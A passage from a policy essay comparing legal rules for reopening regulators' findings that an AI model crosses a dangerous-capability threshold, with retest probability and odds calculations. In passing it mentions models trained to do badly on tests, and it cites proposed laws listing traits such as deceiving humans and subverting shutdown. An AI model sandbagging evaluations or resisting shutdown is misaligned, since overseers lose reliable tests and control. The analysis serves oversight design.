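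The Clean Air Act test excludes the study for much the same reason. The developer could have run the study during the comment period, so raising the objection then was not impracticable. If the grounds instead arose when the developer finished the study, they arose after 2 April.

The railway board would at least read the petition. Barrington's updated traffic study counted as new because it used later traffic, whereas the developer's model has not changed since the finding. The Board also rejects evidence that appears "cumulative", meaning more of the same, and another score for the same ability looks cumulative. The developer's best argument is that written answers marked by virologists are a different kind of evidence from multiple choice. The nuclear regulator would probably refuse to reopen the finding because the study doesn't make a different result likely.

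A journal editor would not normally retract a paper just because another study disagreed with it. The editor might publish the new study and let readers compare the two, as *Science* did with the arsenic-life paper in 2012. If the new study also exposed a possible defect in the first test, an expression of concern would be appropriate during the investigation.

Article 52(5) is much easier to satisfy. The study did not exist on 1 February, so it is literally a reason that has arisen since the decision. From 1 August the Commission must take it into account, though it may still decline to reassess. It is odd that an inconclusive study qualifies more easily than proof that the original score was wrong. The article also doesn't require the developer to disclose any less favorable studies it ran.

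### Variant C: a retrained model

In variant C, nobody claims the finding was mistaken. Article 61 excludes the request because the retraining is a later event, like Yugoslavia's admission to the United Nations. A journal editor has no reason to retract a paper that was accurate about its subject. Under the Clean Air Act, the grounds arose two months too late, so the developer could only ask for a new rule. Courts seldom overturn a refusal to make one.

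The railway board's rule covers the case because "substantially changed circumstances" is one of its three grounds. A fall from 62% to 24% is substantial, whereas Barrington's evidence of growing traffic failed largely because the changes were modest. Article 52(5) also fits, since the retraining happened after the decision and the Commission must ask whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks.

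Under either rule, the parties would probably argue about whether the ability is gone. If an outsider could restore it with a little more training, the Commission might treat the change as a mere safeguard.

The nuclear rule is harder to apply. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, the developer must show that a different result "would be or would have been likely" if the regulator had considered the new evidence initially. The words "would be" may leave room for later events, but the regulator could not have considered the retrained model in January because it did not yet exist. A new application is the more natural course, just as a reactor operator who replaces a faulty part would ask for a changed licence without claiming that the old decision was wrong.

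The developer might try to avoid having to reopen the finding by arguing that the retrained model is a different model, which the halt never covered. Whether that argument worked would depend on the wording of the order. It would not work with the European Commission, which regards a retrained model as the same model.

### Adding an expert trial

Suppose the regulator had a second ground for its finding. Forty people with basic training in biology each planned a laboratory procedure, half of them with the model's help. Expert judges rated 11 of the 20 plans made with the model workable, compared with 4 of the 20 made without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in forty. The regulator wrote in its decision that the trial and the test score were each enough to justify the halt.

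Variant A now fails under most of the rules, although the answer key is as wrong as before. A court applying Article 61 as the International Court of Justice did in El Salvador's case would not examine the key. The railway board and the nuclear regulator would refuse to reopen the finding because the outcome would be the same. The EPA would say that the objection was not of central relevance, as it did about the mistakes in the IPCC's report. Under Article 52(5), the Commission could keep the designation based on the trial, whichever reading of "arisen since" is right.

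Under COPE's guidelines, the editor would publish a correction to the score but keep the paper, since its conclusion still has support. Under the other rules, a failed request leaves the 62% figure in the official finding, and the regulator might rely on it later when it assesses the model's successor.

The developer has two ways to answer the second ground. If the regulator had not specified that each ground was enough on its own, the developer could argue that the score made the difference. Tunisia made that argument about its concessions and lost, but the ICJ had half a dozen other circumstances to rely on, whereas the trial is a single piece of evidence with a fair chance of being a fluke. The developer might also find that both grounds share a flaw. If the judges had marked the plans against the same outdated manual, correcting it could undermine the trial as well as the test.

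The expert trial weakens variant C much less. Both grounds describe the model before the retraining, so the retraining can address both. But a low score on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that the retrained model is useless to a beginner planning a procedure. The regulator could reasonably ask for a new trial, which takes far longer than rerunning a test. The expert trial also reduces variant B's already small chance of success.

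### The results compared

The last column shows what changes when the regulator also has the trial and has stated that either ground is enough.

| Rule | A: faulty key (47%) | B: new study (45%) | C: retrained model (24%) | With the expert trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 61 (ICJ) | Succeeds, because the developer could not have seen the key | Fails on diligence | Fails, because it is a later event | A fails, as the key is not decisive |
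| US railway board | Heard, and probably succeeds at the Board's discretion | Heard, but probably fails as cumulative | Heard, and probably succeeds as changed circumstances | A fails; C needs a new trial |
| US nuclear regulator | Probably succeeds if the developer files promptly | Fails, because a different result is not likely | Doubtful; a new application fits better | A fails, as the result would be the same |
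| Clean Air Act | Probably heard and succeeds, because nobody could practicably object earlier | Not heard, because the developer could have objected earlier | Not heard, because the grounds arose after 60 days | A fails, as the key is not of central relevance |
| COPE | Succeeds; the editor retracts | No retraction without a defect in the first test | No retraction, because the finding was accurate | A leads to a correction only |
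| Article 52(5) | Waits until 1 August; succeeds only on the broader reading | Heard from 1 August; the Commission may refuse | Heard from 1 August; probably succeeds if the ability is gone | A probably fails; C needs a new trial |

The results vary so much because the three requests imply different things about the original finding. In variant A, applying the regulator's own method correctly gives the opposite result, so the regulator only has to check the correction and see whether the new score is above or below the threshold. In variant C, the regulator was right in February and has to decide what the model can do now and whether the change will last.

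A rule made for one of these problems handles the other badly. Article 61 can correct a wrong answer key but gives the developer of the retrained model no way to end its halt. This gap matters less for states, which can replace an outdated boundary by treaty. Article 52(5) has the opposite strength and weakness, and its six-month wait suits retraining much better than a wrong answer key.

Variant B is difficult in another way, because the regulator can't tell whether it made a mistake without judging which method is better. Most of the rules exclude such evidence through a diligence test or a deadline before anyone makes that judgment. A developer could nearly always have run another study sooner, so a strict diligence test excludes excellent studies along with poor ones. Article 52(5) has no such test, so it admits both.

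The railway board's rule comes closest to covering everything, because its three grounds together fit all three variants. But it depends on the Board's willingness to act, and the Board would have to deal with every new study, even if a developer commissioned one each month.

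## Rules for reversing an AI threshold finding

A developer that commissions a new study every month will eventually get one that suggests its model is safe, even if the model is dangerous. A rule for reversing AI threshold findings therefore has to limit the weight given to such studies while still allowing real mistakes to be discovered.

### Counting retests

Suppose again that a model is over the line but scores below it by chance in one retest out of ten. A score below the line is a pass for the developer. If q is the chance of passing one retest, the model fails all of n independent retests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ and passes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1, the chance of at least one pass is 41% for five retests and 99.6% for one retest a week for a year.

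A regulator can remove most of this advantage by making the developer declare its retests in advance and counting every result. If the developer must announce five retests and pass at least three, a model that passes a single retest one time in ten succeeds less than 1% of the time. Pooling the answers works better still. If passing means scoring below 50% on a 200-question test, a model that passes one time in ten can answer a little over 54% of such questions. If the regulator combines five fresh sets of questions, that model scores below 50% on the whole 1,000 only about 0.3% of the time.

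The drawback is that harmless models just below the line will sometimes reach it on the pooled test. A model that can answer 49% of the questions would score 50% or more about 27% of the time. This error rate seems tolerable, since such a model is hardly safer than one that can answer 51%.

Retests are independent only if the questions are new. Running the same 200 questions again shows how much the model's answers vary, but not whether the questions happened to suit the model. The regulator should also fix the tools and the token budget beforehand.

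The regulator cannot stop private trial runs, but it doesn't need to if the official retest uses questions the developer has never seen. A model that is over the threshold and has a 10% chance of passing the retest will still have that chance after a hundred private runs, unless the developer uses them to train the model to do badly. The developer mostly learns from these runs whether a retest is worth requesting.

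### How strong the new evidence must be

Odds make the decisiveness test more exact. A regulator that is 80% sure a model is over the line puts the odds at 4 to 1. To update those odds, it divides them by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the finding is false than if it is true. If the evidence is four times likelier, the odds fall to even.

If models over the threshold pass a retest 10% of the time and models under it pass 90% of the time, a pass is nine times as likely when a finding that a model is over the threshold is false. One pass would change odds of 4 to 1 for the finding to 9 to 4 against it.

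Now suppose the developer ran five retests and reported only the one it passed. Nearly every model under the line would pass at least one of five, but so would 41% of models over it. The pass is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely if the finding is false as if it is true, and the odds remain about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the finding. If the regulator learns that the model failed the other four, those odds rise to about 2,900 to 1. Whether a pass overturns a finding therefore depends on how many retests the developer ran.

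Lifting a halt should take more than even odds that the finding is false if lifting one by mistake does more harm than keeping one by mistake. If it does ten times more harm, the regulator should keep a model halted as long as the odds that it is over the line are better than 1 to 10. Reversing a finding held at 4 to 1 then takes evidence at least 40 times likelier if the finding is false than if it is true. One passed retest is only nine times likelier, so it is not enough, but two passes out of two declared retests are 81 times likelier, so they are.

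The same reasoning applies to precautionary findings, like those about Claude Opus 4 and Astra, in which the company could not rule out a dangerous ability. Suppose a regulator halts a model that has a one in four chance of being over the line, or odds of 1 to 3. Asking later whether the finding is "probably wrong" would be pointless, because it was probably wrong when it was made. Bringing the odds below 1 to 10 takes evidence that is about 3.3 times likelier if the model is under the line than if it is over, and one declared pass is enough. That seems right, since a halt based on thin evidence should be easier to lift.

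Discredited evidence has a different effect, because the regulator must remove whatever weight it gave that evidence. Suppose the regulator started at even odds, and a test and an expert trial each doubled them, giving 4 to 1. If the test turns out to have a faulty answer key, the odds fall to 2 to 1. Under the ten-to-one rule the halt continues, much as El Salvador's judges held that one good ground was enough. But the regulator would still record that its case was weaker, which would matter if someone later found a flaw in the trial.

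No regulator will know these numbers precisely, and invented precision could mislead people. The main benefit would come from recording, when the regulator makes the finding, how confident it is and how much each ground contributes. Such a record would have spared the ICJ the argument over its 1992 judgment on El Salvador. If the threshold is itself a test score, the regulator can correct a faulty answer key without estimating odds.

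### Strict, open, delayed or temporary

The case for a strict rule like Article 61 is stronger for AI than the ICJ's record might suggest. A diligence test makes the developer run its best studies before the finding, when the regulator can weigh them all together, and it rules out most repeated retests. A strict rule also guards against the release of a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can undo. A government that has halted its own companies may want assurance that rival governments cannot easily lift their halts.

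But a developer may have only days between a test and a finding, which leaves little time to run its best studies. A strict rule would also need a separate procedure for retrained models.

The journal model would let anyone report a fault at any time. The best argument for it is that, as with scientific papers, few people lose anything when someone corrects a false finding. An error in an answer key is still an error after five years, and the person who notices it may be a graduate student who has never dealt with the developer. If a fault came to light after a deadline, the regulator would have to enforce a finding it knew to be wrong. The model's weakness is that it would also let in second studies that show no fault in the original. A developer may lose money every day until the regulator reverses the finding, and few journal editors face that kind of pressure from an author.

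A waiting period like the EU's limits the number of retests. A model with a 10% chance of passing each retest (q = 0.1) has a 19% chance of passing at least once in a year if it is retested every six months, compared with 99.6% if it is retested every week. The wait also lets the regulator plan its work and gives the developer time to retrain the model. However, six retests over three years give a 47% chance, so the wait only delays a lucky pass unless the regulator combines the results. A sensible version would exempt retests prompted by a faulty answer key.

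The remaining option is a finding that lapses after, say, a year unless the regulator renews it on fresh evidence. The regulator then has to show that the model still exceeds the threshold, and the developer doesn't have to prove that the original finding was mistaken. An error in the old test's answer key no longer affects the outcome, even if nobody ever notices it. Retrained models are routinely reassessed, and the regulator can let a bad finding lapse without admitting an error.

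*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses a similar device. It accompanies a book that argues against building *superintelligence*, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An international agency would enforce limits on the computation used in training. If delay would be a security risk, the agency's Director-General could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council has fifteen members and a quorum of ten, so six votes could be enough to keep the change. The procedure covers thresholds, not findings about particular models, but it would suit an emergency halt equally well.

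A sound finding could lapse because the agency is short of staff, the council splits evenly, or the developer delays the renewal test until time runs out. As a safeguard, the parts of an order could expire separately. A ban on further training could lapse after a year, while a ban on publishing the weights stayed until the regulator lifted it. Delays caused by the developer would not count toward the time limit.

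### How proposed halts would end

Most proposed halts on advanced AI would end when institutions or scientific knowledge improve, regardless of what anyone learns about a particular model. The clearest example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

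The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure as in the EU's presumption. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). A company would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The pause doesn't depend on any finding that a model is dangerous, so proving a model harmless would not shorten it, and the only error that could matter is a miscount of the operations.

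Sanders had already introduced a bill in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI.

The permanent ban in the September bill does require a judgment about each system. It covers superintelligence and any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes the first trait as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

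A developer would struggle to show that such a finding was mistaken. Reason notes that people could debate whether the doubling METR measured at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. It adds that, according to the sponsors, today's models can already automate research. If they are right, the first trait describes the leading models in general, and no retest would clear them. A claim that something "could lead to" a result is as hard to disprove as Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out a dangerous ability in Opus 4.

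Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes no way to contest a finding, though a summary that short might omit one. It does have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. That could allow a finding to be reversed for a retrained model, but a wrongly classified model has no dangerous capability to remove.

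Two other parts of the bill would make mistakes hard to correct. The ban covers possessing a system with a precursor trait, so a developer might not be allowed to keep the model it needed to retest. The department would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence, and nobody could retest a model destroyed by mistake unless the regulator had kept a sealed copy. Destruction should therefore wait until every request to reopen has ended, but a ban on publishing weights should stay in force throughout.

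The draft agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, are less specific about when a halt should end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would keep the restrictions until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions include years of success in alignment research and a consensus that its methods work, but the exact conditions are left open to debate.

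MIRI argues that because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, governments should set conservative limits and stop before anyone trains such a model. Its *Summary* (2026) describes limits based on training operations. Such a limit deliberately stops some harmless models, so a developer that proved its model harmless would not have shown that the finding was mistaken. This avoids arguments about test scores, but a limit that seems strict now could be too loose within a year or two, because by the 2025 draft's estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

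Under *If Anyone Builds It*'s version of the treaty, the Director-General can use the emergency power only where inaction would be a security risk, so in practice only to tighten limits. Loosening them would need the council's approval first. The treaty also commits its parties to a dispute resolution process meant to avoid unnecessary action against one another.

Under *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, a request to approve a training run succeeds if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that time without limit by giving notice, and governments may appeal excessive delays to the Director or the council. An agency's failure to respond should not lift a halt on a model already found dangerous, but a right to appeal against delay would fit a reopening rule well. Such a right could have helped the US manufacturers who waited for the EPA to answer their petitions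 about PVC.

### Who asks, who decides and who sees the test

The EU lets only the provider ask for a reassessment, and the draft treaty gives governments the right to appeal against delay. Under a similar treaty rule, a company with a faulty finding would depend on its government to take up the case, as the Lehigh Valley Railroad did. There is little reason to limit who may ask for a finding to be reopened because of an error in the test. A laboratory that discovers its own answer key is wrong should be able to report it, and so should a rival's virologist. But retests use up secret questions and cost money, so the right to demand one could belong to the developer alone.

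The body that made the original finding understands the test and can correct scoring errors in a day. It is a poor judge of how much its own mistake mattered, as the ICJ's careful rereading of its Tunisian judgment suggests. A new panel has no reputation to defend, but it has to reconstruct the original body's reasoning. It would be reasonable for the original body to correct arithmetic and answer keys and for a new panel to assess contested evidence. The proposal described in *new ai safety treaty paper out* would create an international network of AI safety institutes with the power to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The network could supply new panels by having one country's institute review another's finding.

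Reviewers need to see the test, but secrecy makes that difficult. Developers could train on any questions the regulator publishes, and questions about pathogens may be dangerous to publish anyway. But if the regulator publishes nothing, only the people who wrote the test can find its mistakes. As a compromise, the regulator could let an outside expert chosen by the developer inspect the answer key under a duty of confidence, without passing anything to the developer's engineers. The regulator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the key on the day of the test, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the key.

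The expert should check every question without knowing how the model answered. Suppose a model scores 104 out of 200, or 52%, and the answer key has twelve errors. Six of them marked the model's wrong answers as correct, and six marked its correct answers as wrong, so the corrected score is still 104. An expert who looked only for wrong answers marked correct would report 98, or 49%, and the model would appear to have been below the threshold.

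### While the request is pending, and after it succeeds

A halt should normally continue while the regulator considers a request for reversal, because otherwise a developer could suspend any finding by filing a request. Delay hurts the developer of a harmless model, so the regulator should have a deadline too. The US National Academies' target of a final or interim notice by twelve weeks would be a useful starting point for contested evidence, but a request based on a faulty answer key should be decided within days.

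The regulator could also relax a halt in stages. If the new evidence is strong but incomplete, the regulator might first allow safety research on the model, then limited use through the company's servers, where the company can cut off access again. Publishing the weights would come last. A public notice that the finding is under review, like a journal's expression of concern, would warn others not to rely on the finding in the meantime.

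A regulator should be able to reinstate a reversed finding. When a finding is withdrawn because of a bad key, only the original evidence has failed, and the model may still be dangerous. In the virus example, it would be sensible to retest with a sound key after the corrected score of 76. But the developer will have spent money after the reversal, so its duties should run from the date of reinstatement, not the date of the original finding. If the developer published the weights in the meantime, reinstatement would come too late to matter much, which is another reason to retest before lifting the last restriction.

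Regulators can also get a false result by repeating tests. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold on any one test, six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A regulator that wants to reinstate a reversed finding should have to declare its tests in advance and count the results that don't support the finding.

### Endless petitions and stubborn regulators

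There are few potential applicants, though companies with billions at stake might keep petitioning. If each of the twelve companies in METR's count of published policies had a halted model and could ask for a retest every six months, the regulator would run 24 retests a year, and it could charge the developers for them.

There might be more reports of errors, and a developer could dispute the wording of sixty questions to get the effect of a retest. The regulator can require each applicant to name the faulty questions and calculate the corrected score, and it can immediately reject any report that would leave the model above the threshold even if every complaint were right. A finding based on a clear score is much easier to defend this way than the EPA's endangerment finding, which allows no such calculation.

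The opposite worry is that a regulator will refuse to admit a mistake, as journals sometimes do. A safety regulator has an even stronger motive to refuse, because everyone will know if it releases a dangerous model, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost if it blocks a harmless one. Deadlines and new panels help, and letting a finding expire spares the regulator the embarrassment of reversing it. But if nobody establishes whether the expired finding was wrong, the same faulty test may be used to block the next model.

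A regulator could run every new test on an older model already known to lack the ability, which would catch some errors before anyone complains. If that model scored above the threshold, the test would be at fault, and the regulator could fix it before using it to make a finding.

Some regulators will be too willing to reverse findings, especially after an election. A rule could require a government to state whether it is lifting a halt because of new facts, a changed model or a new policy. If it relies on new facts, it would have to meet the same standard of evidence as a developer. The government could still release the model by raising the threshold, but it would have to say openly that it now accepts a greater risk.
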